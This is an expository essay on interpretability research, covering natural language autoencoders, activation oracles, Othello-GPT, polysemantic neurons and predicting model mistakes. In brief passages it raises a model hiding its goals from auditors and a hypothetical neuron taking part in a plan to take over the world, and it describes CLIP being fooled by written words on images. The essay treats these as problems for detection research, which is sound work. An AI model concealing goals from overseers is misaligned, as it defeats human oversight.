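If reconstruction is a good guide to accuracy, more training should make descriptions more useful. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested this prediction on Qwen3-8B, using tasks that resemble the audits NLAs are meant for.

Some tasks required Qwen to guess facts that it could not easily report: a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of someone writing in English. With almost all of the 32 ways of asking, Qwen guessed better from NLA descriptions of its activations than from the text. This suggests that the activations contained information that Qwen did not use when asked directly. However, the verbalizer is a whole language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that it could infer things that the activation does not encode.

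Another task comes closer to explaining an output. Each prompt gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to each correct answer, then one with the square next to a wrong answer. The square caused the error if Qwen chose the marked answer but got the question right without the square, and did not if Qwen gave the same wrong answer either way. A judge model then used the NLA's description of the activation at the last square to classify each error as one kind or the other, with 438 examples of each.

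Performance on every task improved during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about a book's period and about how Qwen had solved mathematics problems. On the task with the misleading square, neither further training nor changes to the method helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activation may contain little about what the model would have done without the square. Where descriptions got worse, training may have replaced useful information with information that improved reconstruction more.

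Quoting the text helps reconstruction without explaining what the model is doing with that text. Bazzani and Mossing trained a version of the NLA that read 12 neighbouring activations at once, and its descriptions copied 11.2 consecutive tokens on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. They also trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. This is within the range that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report for Claude, although FVEs for different models are not strictly comparable.

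Rewarding true claims directly seems to help, up to a point. Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 check descriptions against the text and its likely continuations during 50 extra rounds of training. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, with little downside except on one task. When they rewarded accuracy throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For example, one called an announcement about a Korean language programme an "academic event or presentation announcement". This kind of reward also applies only to claims that someone can check against a text, not to claims about what the model is doing internally.

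### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that takes an activation and a question about it, such as "What language is this text in?" Karvonen and colleagues introduced the name in 2025. Researchers train oracles on questions whose answers they already know from the source text. In an example from one dataset, a user asks the assistant to include a paradox about quantum mechanics in its next reply, and the oracle gets an activation from the conversation and a question about how the assistant will respond.

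Training penalises an oracle for false answers, but it does not penalise an NLA for false descriptions. An oracle that swapped cats and buses would get its training questions wrong. But the penalty applies only to questions that researchers can already answer, and they have to hope that the oracle will be equally accurate about things they cannot check.

Questions to an oracle can also be leading. If a researcher asks whether a model represents the user as Russian, the oracle can produce a plausible answer from the question alone. An NLA description that mentions Russian unprompted is better evidence. In the language-switching case, the researchers would also have had to suspect the answer before asking.

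Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried turning their verbalizers into oracles by training them further on questions and answers. These oracles did better than ones made directly from Opus 4.6. But first training the model to reproduce the text just before an activation, which takes less compute, often worked as well. Rewording a question shifted scores by up to 10%. One oracle, asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers note that they used a simple training recipe and one narrow dataset, so better oracles are probably possible.

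### Identifying a state and explaining what it does

Šekrst and Geld argue that NLA descriptions mix two kinds of claim. In their example, a description says that a state responds to apologetic words such as "sorry", then adds that the model has decided to soften bad news. The first claim identifies the state, and may be all that the reconstructor needs. The second is about what the state does, and deleting it or replacing it with a false account might leave the score unchanged. If the second claim does affect the reconstruction, the score rewards it for moving the result closer to the activation, whether or not it is true.

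They read Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' deletion experiment in the same way. False claims related to the text helped reconstruction more than unrelated ones, as expected if the score measures closeness. If it measured truth, all false claims should be equally bad. The experiment also covered only claims about the text, so it provides no evidence about claims like "the model is deciding to soften bad news".

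Fraser-Taliente and colleagues would accept most of this. They state that nothing in the training objective ties a description's meaning to the activation, that the verbalizer is a black box, and that claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check than claims about the text. They recommend using NLAs to generate hypotheses and testing them in other ways, as their case studies do. The announcement was less careful. It is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", although it acknowledges that NLA explanations can be wrong.

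The remaining disagreement is whether the advice to check helps where people most need it. Šekrst and Geld think it doesn't, because researchers can trace a language bug to training data but may find nothing comparable when a model may be hiding its goals. They are right that there is no record of the model's beliefs to compare with the description. But researchers can still test what a description of a hidden goal implies about how the model will behave when they alter its internal state.

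Šekrst and Geld propose such a test, using the method from the "rabbit" experiment. A researcher edits only the part of a description about what the state does, and runs both versions through the reconstructor. If the two reconstructions are the same, the score provides no support for that part. If they differ, she adds the difference to the model's activation and checks whether the output changes as the description would lead her to expect.

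BERT doesn't write text, so a copy of it could not easily serve as a verbalizer. But suppose a chatbot made the same mistake about "John danced waltzes across the room", and its NLA described the activation at "waltzes" as "a dance word ending in -es, which the model is treating as a verb". The researcher would change "verb" to "noun" in the description and add the difference between the two reconstructions to the activation. If the description is right, the chatbot should then accept this sentence, and it should reject "John waltzes across the room" when she makes the same edit in that sentence.

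## What changes when a content attribution is corrected

Researchers sometimes use one content attribution for years and then replace it with another. The replacement changes which inputs they expect to activate a state and what they expect an edit to that state to do, but the network and its outputs stay the same. Comparing the old attribution with the new one can therefore show how much getting the content wrong affects their predictions.

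### Thirty disputed images

Suppose two researchers disagree about what a neuron in an image classifier represents. One labels it "cat" and the other "pointed ears". They use each label to predict whether the neuron will be active on each of 1,000 images. The two labels give the same prediction for 970 images, and 900 of these shared predictions are correct. On the other 30 images, only the "pointed ears" predictions are correct.

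| Label | Right on the 970 agreed images | Right on the 30 disputed images | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cat" | 900 | 0 | 90% |
| "Pointed ears" | 900 | 30 | 93% |

Three points sounds small, and a quick check could easily miss it. Someone who looks at 20 of the images at random has a 54% chance of seeing no disputed ones.

But the gap in accuracy between the labels equals the share of disputed images, which depends on where the images come from. At a fox sanctuary, that share might be 40%. If the labels are otherwise as accurate as before, "cat" will be right 56% of the time and "pointed ears" 96%.

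The classifier's mistakes may also be concentrated among the disputed images. Suppose it mislabels 50 of the original 1,000 images, and 25 of those are disputed. Then "cat" is wrong about the neuron in at least half of the mistakes someone might want to explain, even though it is right about 90% of images.

None of this makes "pointed ears" the neuron's true content. It is still wrong about 70 images, and a third label might do better.

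### Black and white, or mine and yours

The clearest real example of a correction concerns Othello-GPT, a small language model that learned to predict legal moves from game transcripts. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. The transcripts list only the squares played, such as "E6", without the colours of the discs.

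In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained probes to read from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Their best linear probe misclassified 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% for the best probe on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer misclassified only 1.7%. They concluded that the model represents the board, and that the representation appears to be nonlinear "in an essential way".

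Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same trained model but changed the question. They asked whether each disc belonged to the current player ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"). These are the best accuracies they report for any layer:

| Probe | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear; black, white or empty | 75.0% |
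| Nonlinear; black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear; mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

A little algebra explains the pattern. Let m be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be 1 if the current player is black and −1 if the current player is white. The disc is black when m × t = 1 and white when m × t = −1. Now suppose that the activation contains m and t, each along its own direction. A linear probe for colour can only compute a sum such as

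um + vt + b

with fixed numbers u, v and b. The sum should be positive for a black disc, which means for m = t = 1 and for m = t = −1. Those two sums add up to 2b, so b would have to be positive. The sum should be negative for the two kinds of white disc, but those sums also add up to 2b, so b would have to be negative. No linear probe can do both. A probe with a hidden layer can work out the product, so the nonlinear probes were probably doing the conversion from "mine" to "black" themselves.

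To see whether the corrected attribution gave better control, we can compare experiments in which both teams edited the model's activations so that it would treat one square differently. Each team took the model's top N moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted how many illegal moves these included and how many legal ones they left out.

Li and colleagues changed the activations in small steps until their probe read the altered board, and repeated this at each later layer. Nanda and colleagues simply added a fixed direction, such as the one for "mine", at every layer. The average numbers of errors were:

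| Edit | No edit | Nonlinear method | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Empty a square | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The new edit was much simpler for changing a disc but hardly more effective, and Nanda and colleagues call the two methods equally effective. The gain in effectiveness was larger for emptying a square, but "empty" means the same thing under both attributions, so that gain probably came from the editing method rather than the corrected content.

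The old edits worked because you can translate between the two descriptions if you know whose turn it is. A black disc is "mine" on black's turn and "yours" on white's. Li and colleagues' method calculated each edit separately from the current activation, so it could push towards "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, while the researchers thought of both edits as "make this disc black". It even worked on boards that legal play cannot reach, where it cut the errors from 2.59 to 0.06.

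Correcting the attribution from "black" to "mine" changes what a researcher should expect when reusing an edit. Adding a fixed direction for "black" would make a disc black whoever was to move, while adding a direction that means "mine" makes it black on black's turn and white on white's. A researcher who found the direction on black's turns and labelled it "black" would therefore predict the wrong colour on every one of white's turns.

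The correction also helped explain other parts of the network. Some attention heads (the units that move information between positions) attend only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's, so each of these heads switches between black's moves and white's from one move to the next. One would expect this if the network keeps track of "mine" and "yours" rather than colours. Nanda and colleagues also found a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped. Subtracting it for one flipped disc reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49, measured against the board on which that disc had not flipped.

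Still, one can debate whether "black" and "white" were the wrong contents or only an inconvenient way to describe the right ones. Nanda and colleagues say their results do not contradict the earlier ones. They imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of a distance. One could call the neuron a nonlinear representation of distance, or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity Newton's law uses. They take the Othello case as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions", because black and white seem the obvious categories to a person looking at the board.

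Both attributions include the claim that the model represents the board, and this claim has held up well. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that the models' states could be matched to the board without supervision with up to 99% accuracy, and that the models learned similar board features.

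But neither attribution explains every move. From about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT increasingly determines the legal moves before the layer where its representation of the board is complete. It may use a simpler method for nearly full boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. Editing the board representation still changes its late moves in the right way, leaving 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit. So an edit can have the predicted effect even when the network could have reached its answer another way.

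### From cats and cars to a pointed shape

In Othello the two attributions are easy to translate into each other, but this is not true for the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. For years it was the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual account, which is that, as far as anyone can tell, cats and cars do not share an underlying feature and the neuron came to respond to both by chance.

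The correction comes from Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that helped make the neuron well known. In his October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that the neuron responds to a pointed V shape. He had seen the grid of cat and car images hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds asking what one thing they might have in common. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis.

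The two labels lead to different expectations about images of other things. The responses in the last column come from the Hindustan Times and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*:

| Image | "Cats or car fronts" | "V shape" | Reported response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's face | active | active | active |
| Fox's face | silent | active | active |
| V-shaped flames | silent | active | active |
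| Pool table | silent | active (at the corners) | active |
| Snail's shell | silent | silent | silent |

The old label would have done well on photographs of pets and cars, but it fails on foxes, flames and pool tables, where the two labels disagree and the new one does better. Rounded shapes also lower the neuron's activation, which makes sense if the neuron compares shapes but would be strange for a cat-and-car detector.

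The new label isn't perfect either. Someone who had only the words "V shape" might expect the neuron to respond to a Dobermann's face, since a Dobermann has a narrow muzzle and often pointed ears, but it doesn't. It is also less obvious how cat legs fit the label.

As with the neuron for cats and foxes, the label affects where a researcher should look for an error. If the classifier labels a car "cat" while this neuron is active, the new label implies that the fault is in later layers, where a V shape was enough to produce the answer "cat". The new label doesn't by itself give anyone more control, because switching the neuron off has the same effects under either label. But someone who wanted to switch it off to prevent this error would now know to check how that affects the classification of foxes and flames.

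Looking for one meaning behind a list of things that activate a neuron is risky, because a clever person can nearly always find one. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic commentary on the essay, describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, among other things. They seem unrelated, but Italy produces all of them. The neuron might represent Italian products, or the link might only show the ingenuity of whoever found it. Testing this would require showing the network Italian products that were not on the list, and sports cars from Japan. Pool tables are similarly good evidence for the V shape, provided that Cammarata did not already have them in mind when he thought of it.

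### Whether most neurons have one meaning

Cammarata also claims that researchers misread polysemantic neurons in general. Researchers usually explained these neurons by superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more things than they have neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes polysemantic neurons as a roadblock for the original project of reverse engineering InceptionV1, and applies sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers to get past it.

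Cammarata now says that superposition was the wrong explanation for this network. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, and he blames problems with its architecture, which weak tools made worse. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret in versions that have the same size and training data but a later, improved architecture. If so, a shortage of neurons can't have been the whole problem. But the improved versions have different weights, so their neurons are not direct evidence about what any neuron in the original represents.

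Instead of superposition, he proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gains new, related meanings during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who labelled this neuron "iy" would wrongly expect it to ignore "do it yourself". Another neuron, in a frontier language model, responded mostly to "pr" but also to web addresses full of apparently random characters. When he decoded the addresses, he found words containing "pr".

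He also has figures for whole language models. In GPT-2 XL, the model whose neurons OpenAI labelled with GPT-4 in 2023, the Hindustan Times reports that he had managed to interpret only 1.7% of the neurons at that time. He now reckons that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have just one main meaning. For the much newer Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. (A pole seems to be one side of a neuron's activity, positive or negative, so a neuron with a different meaning on each side could count as two clean poles.)

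With a sample of 500, chance could shift the 70% by only about four points either way. The bigger problem is that the old and new figures may measure different things. The 2023 project scored each label by how well it predicted the neuron's activity, whereas the new figure is the share of neurons with one main meaning. A neuron can have one main meaning even if its label predicts its activity poorly. For example, "pointed shape" might correctly name what activates a neuron without indicating that the neuron is ten times more active on a cat's face than on a pool table.

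In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi also warns against reading the figures as a jump from 1.7% to 90% on the same measure. Scoring the new labels for GPT-2 XL by the old method would show how much better they predict the neurons' activity.

Neel Nanda, who worked on the Othello correction and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, is one of the sceptics. IBTimes UK reports that he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too broadly, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The essay gives some grounds for this complaint. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata is willing to count two or three meanings as a single neuron's job, arguing that they are similar from the network's point of view.

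This part of the dispute may be partly about wording. We should expect the neuron to be active on the same texts whether we describe its content as "iy and its offshoots" or as three separate things. The difference matters when another offshoot turns up, because someone who understands what connects the first three has some chance of guessing the fourth.

Nanda also worries, the Hindustan Times reports, that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but find it hard to guarantee a complete picture. In the article's example, a neuron for pointed objects becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Both labels could be correct without revealing the plan. Cammarata answers that understanding compounds, as in a jigsaw puzzle, because each neuron that researchers explain constrains the explanations of its neighbours. He calls it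 highly speculative that this will be most of what interpretability needs, and a technical companion paper is still to come.

### One direction in two collections of text

The neuron's strongest examples misled people because they happened to be of cats and cars. In text, the same state can get two convincing labels, depending on which examples are chosen. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) found that the sentences that most strongly activate a neuron or direction in BERT may share an obvious theme in one collection of text and a quite different theme in another. The paper attributes this partly to each collection covering only a narrow range of English.

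For example, suppose a direction's activity on a sentence is a + b, where a is high for sports results and b is high for direct speech. An encyclopedia contains hardly any direct speech, so b is close to 0 there and the most active sentences are all sports results. A researcher who has only the encyclopedia will label the direction "sports results", and the label will keep working on new articles. A researcher who has only novels, where a is close to 0 because sports results are rare, will see that the most active sentences are all speech and will have just as much success with the label "direct speech".

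Neither would notice a problem until they swapped collections. A newspaper would also surprise them both, since the sentence that produces the strongest activation there might be a footballer's comment on the final score.

Each label is good enough for predicting activity in its own collection. But the researcher with the encyclopedia would be unwise to use hers to steer the model, because she doesn't know that the direction has anything to do with speech.

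### Texture and shape

People also make attributions about a model as a whole rather than a particular state. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos et al., 2019) found that the convolutional networks it tested, which belong to the same family of image classifiers as InceptionV1, relied more on texture than on shape. This corrects the natural assumption that such networks recognise a cat by its shape. The test used pictures in which the two cues conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People mostly answered "cat", whereas the networks mostly classified the picture as "elephant".

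On ordinary photographs, the old attribution (shape) and the corrected one (texture) both predict the right answer, because nearly everything with the shape of a cat also has fur. Their predictions differ on altered pictures, where the old attribution was usually wrong. The correction was also useful for control, because it gave the team a reason to train a network on pictures whose original textures they had replaced. That network relied much more on shape and performed better on many kinds of distorted images.

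*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert et al., 2025) disputes the new attribution in turn. It argues that forcing a network to choose between two cues is a poor way to measure how much it relies on each. Burgert and colleagues instead remove shape, texture or colour separately, and conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shapes, meaning small parts of an outline rather than the whole.

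This would not undo the result with the cat and the elephant skin or the earlier team's prediction for such pictures, since a network that uses only local shapes could also miss the cat's overall outline. But "texture" would be the wrong explanation of why the prediction succeeded, and it would mislead us about which kinds of damage to an image matter most.

### When a wrong content is good enough

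A wrong content attribution may not matter if the only aim is to stop an error on one input. A researcher who has found the neuron that makes the classifier mislabel a certain car can suppress that neuron, and the effect will be the same whether she thinks of it as a cat neuron, a V-shape neuron or number 55. Her label also does no harm on inputs where the rival labels agree, but she needs some idea of what the rivals are to know which inputs those are.

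Anyone deciding what to do about inputs she hasn't looked at needs the correct content attribution, or something that translates into it. This includes anyone repairing a network by further training, because she has to choose the new examples.

Suppose BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher finds a state at "waltzes" that causes the error. If the state represents verbs, she should train BERT on more sentences with nouns that are easily mistaken for verbs, such as "She took a walk." If it represents words that end in "-es", she should choose sentences with words like "tomatoes" and "potatoes". Editing the state could make BERT accept the sentence in either case, so she couldn't tell from a successful edit which sentences to collect.

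## Predicting outputs on new kinds of input

The researcher could choose between "verb" and "ends in -es" by predicting BERT's answers to new sentences instead of editing the state. If the state misfires on nouns that look like verbs, BERT should wrongly reject some sentences like "She took a walk" but have no special trouble with "She bought tomatoes". If the state responds to the ending, she should see the opposite. She has to write down her predictions before running BERT so that she can't adjust the attribution to fit the outputs.

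*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar point about a translation model that chooses between masculine and feminine forms. One of the model's internal states may represent a person's gender, or it may represent a profession, which the model uses as a proxy for gender. Both readings fit the results when researchers repeat the original experiments. Researchers can tell them apart only by testing new kinds of input for which the two readings predict different translations.

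Predicting outputs on new inputs is harder than fitting old ones because three conditions must hold at once. The state has to respond to the new inputs as its label describes, later layers have to use it as they did before, and no other part of the network can determine the output instead. If each condition holds for 90% of the new inputs, independently of the others, all three hold for only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of them, and the prediction is well supported only for those inputs.

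### Two rules for brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as true or false. By the counting rule, a string is true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that at no point have more brackets closed than opened. All the training strings satisfied both rules or neither, so a model could learn either one:

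| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| (())() | true | true | training |
| (()((( | false | false | training |
|)(() | true | false | prediction |

Every model classified at least 99% of new strings of the kind used in training correctly. On 1,000 strings of the third kind, some models always output "true" and others nearly always output "false".

To predict which models would follow the nesting rule, the researchers looked at attention in each model as it processed familiar strings. At the end of the string, where the model gives its answer, some attention heads consistently distinguished positions where more brackets had closed than opened from the rest. (In the third string, only the third bracket is such a position.) The researchers expected models with a head like this to follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of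 those with such a head did so on most of the new strings. However, only 68% of the models that followed the nesting rule had such a head.

Li and colleagues then fitted several predictors on some models and tested them on others. The scores below are AUROCs for identifying the models that follow the nesting rule, where guessing would give 0.5.

| Predictor | New models, familiar training settings | New training settings |
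|---|---|---|
| The head described above | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings were the number of layers, the number of heads and how strongly training kept the weights small. Someone who had already seen how similar models behave would best predict a new model's behavior from these settings alone. For a combination of settings they had never seen, the settings would be almost useless, but the model's internal states would still help.

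Whether the content helped is less clear. General statistics that do not involve nesting, such as the largest attention weight and the average position attended to, predicted slightly better than the head. But the attribution suggests which rule a model with the head will follow before anyone has seen a model classify the new strings, whereas the statistics can't be used to predict until someone has fitted them to models whose behaviour is known.

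A second experiment used 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. In training, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gave the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The rules differ for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where the first rule produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Of the 59 models with a head that attends to the main auxiliary, 76% moved that auxiliary in new sentences, and these made up 85% of all the models that did. By these figures, about 53 of the 79 models moved the main auxiliary. Predicting that only the models with such a head would do so is right about 72% of the time, compared with 67% for predicting that every model would.

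### Predictive states that do not cause the output

Li and colleagues tested whether heads that track nesting help a bracket model apply the nesting rule. They forced all of the model's heads to spread their attention evenly. Models whose heads always favoured the offending positions then followed the rule less often, as one would expect if those heads helped. But most of the heads that had helped predict which models would use the rule were of another type, which favours those positions only if the whole string ends with too many closed brackets. Where heads behaved this way on the new strings, the same change made models follow the rule more often, so these heads had been hindering its use.

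Li and colleagues suggest that such heads are a side effect of learning the rule, or that they malfunction on new strings. A researcher who labelled one "checks the nesting" could correctly predict which models follow the rule but be wrong about the effect of removing the head. In the English experiment, removing the heads made almost no difference, so the reversal does not always occur.

Interventions on familiar inputs wouldn't have been enough to predict how the models handle new ones either. Spreading the attention evenly reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and the size of a model's drop correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effect on new strings. The models may have backup mechanisms that work only on familiar strings.

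Eighteen of the single-layer models classified each new string by its first bracket alone, a rule that would have got half of the false training strings wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the models learned this rule early in training and later learned to suppress it, but only on familiar kinds of strings. Someone who had correctly described everything these models used on familiar strings would still have mispredicted their answers to the new ones.

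### Predicting whether an answer is right

Bracket models are small, and most people who want to explain an output have only one model to study. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, worked mainly with one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to predict which of its answers would be correct. They used five tasks:

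- picking out the name that occurs only once in a sentence;
- saying whether a price falls within a range;
- naming a city's country;
- answering multiple-choice exam questions;
- following an instruction not to discuss Harry Potter.

For each task, the researchers made two changes, such as adding typos or switching to another currency, that should not affect the right answer but made the model less accurate.

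Their best method, counterfactual simulation, relies on earlier work that located the states the model uses for each task. Suppose a prompt in a new format asks for Kyoto's country and the model answers "Japan". The researchers take the part of the activation that represents the country and insert it into the model's runs on familiar prompts about other cities, all of which it had answered correctly. If those runs now end in "Japan", the state that normally determines the answer probably also determined the answer to the new prompt, and the method predicts that this answer is right. Otherwise, the model probably produced the answer in some other way, and the method predicts a mistake.

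The researchers compared this with the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its own words, and with a probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activation at the end of the prompt. Here are the AUROCs for one change to each of four tasks, with the best version of each method:

| Change to the prompt | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
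| Prices in another currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Example cities all in Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions with a distracting extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Reworded Harry Potter question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes. The probe's results show that a good fit can be misleading. It scored 0.955 on familiar prompts about prices, better than counterfactual simulation's 0.907, but did little better than guessing when the currency changed. Confidence remained a good predictor only when the change was mild. With example cities from Vietnam, which hardly affected the model's accuracy, confidence scored 0.933 and counterfactual simulation 0.932. With cities from Suriname, confidence fell to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation scored 0.931.

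This is good evidence that finding the states a model uses helps to predict its mistakes, and that it can add to what the outputs alone reveal. But in the city task, the method detects whether the usual mechanism produced the answer, which tends to go with success, and its predictions don't depend on whether the state represents the right country. If the model's state represented Kyoto as being in China, copying it would produce "China" every time, and the method would confidently predict that "China" was right. A method that depends more directly on content, by checking how clearly the state represents one country, scored only 0.652 on the prompts with Surinamese cities.

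Content matters more in the task about names, where the state is supposed to represent whether the answer is the first or the second name in the sentence. If a researcher copies a state that represents "first" from a sentence about Anna and Tom into one about Maria and Paul, the model should output "Maria". A state that represented the name "Anna" instead would fail this test. The method was almost perfect on familiar prompts (0.999), and it could not have predicted the name without the content.

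Even so, Huang and colleagues predict only whether an answer is right, and they must first run the model on the new prompt. The researcher with the "waltzes" sentence wants to name other sentences that BERT will get wrong, which is a harder task.

Huang and colleagues also conclude that the most reliable predictors are states that cause the output. This seems to conflict with the bracket study, but the two studies address different questions. A head can be a sign of how a model was trained, and so of which rule it learned, without helping to apply the rule. Such a head is useful for comparing hundreds of models trained on the same task, but there is less reason to expect its activity to show which of one model's answers are wrong. Causing the output is not enough to make a state a good predictor of mistakes either, since Huang and colleagues found states in early layers that strongly affected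 the answer but predicted mistakes poorly. This is probably because the model computes those states easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

### Known names and invented answers

Chatbots sometimes invent facts, and one explanation is that they mistake an unfamiliar subject for a familiar one. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024) looked for states that would support this explanation in Gemma 2, a family of language models from Google. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Then they searched sparse autoencoders for features that were active at the end of a known name but not an unknown one, or the reverse, for all four kinds of subject.

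The "unknown" feature is active on "Michael Joordan" and on a film called "20 Angry Men". The labels were also tested on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As predicted, features for unknown subjects were active more often on these titles, and features for known subjects less often.

Ferrando and colleagues also steered a chat version of the model while it answered 100 questions about unknown subjects. Adding the "unknown" direction made it refuse nearly all of them. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. The added directions were about twice as long as a typical activation, so some of the effect could come from pushing the model outside its normal range. But the "unknown" direction also had the more specific effect of reducing how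 much later heads attend to the name when they retrieve facts about it.

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues reported a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, and features for known names suppress this default. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, invented answers can occur when the model recognises a name but lacks the specific facts. If so, the model should invent answers most often about people whose names it recognises but has learned few facts about, and less often about people whose names it doesn't recognise, because it will decline to answer. The Gemma experiments can't confirm this, because Ferrando and colleagues kept only subjects that were clearly known or clearly unknown.

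By Harding's standard, the "known" state misrepresents the input only if it leads later layers to treat the input as having a property it lacks. Whether the state is wrong when a model invents an answer therefore depends on whether it means "this name is familiar" or "I can answer this question". Suppose someone asks for the title of a famous chemist's first paper, and the model makes one up. The state is false if it means "I can answer this question", but correct if it means "this name is familiar", in which case the fault lies in treating familiarity as a reason to answer.

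For the features that Ferrando and colleagues found, "familiar" seems more plausible. Gemma processes text from left to right, so the activation at a name can't depend on later words. After "The chemist Marie Curie", the activation is the same whether the text continues with "was born in" or "owned a cat called", so it can't represent that the model knows one of these answers but not the other. An activation later in the text could still represent something more specific. Making the model decline to answer doesn't show which of the two contents the features have, because the same edit also makes it decline questions about famous players.

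The Wilson Brown case looks more like a misrepresentation, since the state is wrong even if it means only "familiar". But the researchers produced that state themselves, so the experiment shows that a false "known" state can lead to an invented answer, not how often this happens without intervention.

A model's internal state can also correctly represent what the model doesn't know, yet have little effect on its answer. *Abstention geometry*, a forum post about Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, reports that the model represents whether a question has an answer separately from its tendency to decline. Another post, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, tried similar features in Arabic, where the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering still worked on this false fact. The model plainly recognises the name, so the mistake must come from what it retrieves.

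Ferrando and colleagues predicted mistakes more directly, using a different feature in an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B. They chose the feature because its activity just before an answer differed between right and wrong answers. On questions they had held back, it distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the feature is active on sentences such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation", which makes "unknown" a reasonable label. But the prediction did not depend on that label, because the researchers had selected the feature for its link with mistakes.

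### A written word changes the classification

An attribution is more impressive when it helps researchers find a mistake by the network that they had no other reason to expect. CLIP is an OpenAI model that learned to match images with text, and it can classify an image by selecting which of several labels fits best. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes neurons in CLIP that respond to the same thing whether it appears in a photograph, in a drawing or as a written word.

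If a neuron responds to an object and its written name in the same way, and later steps rely on that neuron, then writing a word on an object should change how CLIP classifies the object. When the team wrote "iPod" eight times across a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. CLIP also classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" label as an iPod, as The Decoder reports. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* attributes this weakness to the same abstraction that lets the neurons recognise a thing in very different forms.

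Someone who knew only that CLIP can read might have guessed that the word "iPod" would have this effect. The same person would be less likely to guess that putting several dollar signs on a picture of a poodle makes CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. The dollar signs activate a neuron that responds to finance. Predicting the result requires knowing what that neuron represents, because the picture contains no word to read and a dollar sign doesn't look like a piggy bank. The poodle is therefore a better test of the attribution than the meerkat, though it is only one picture.

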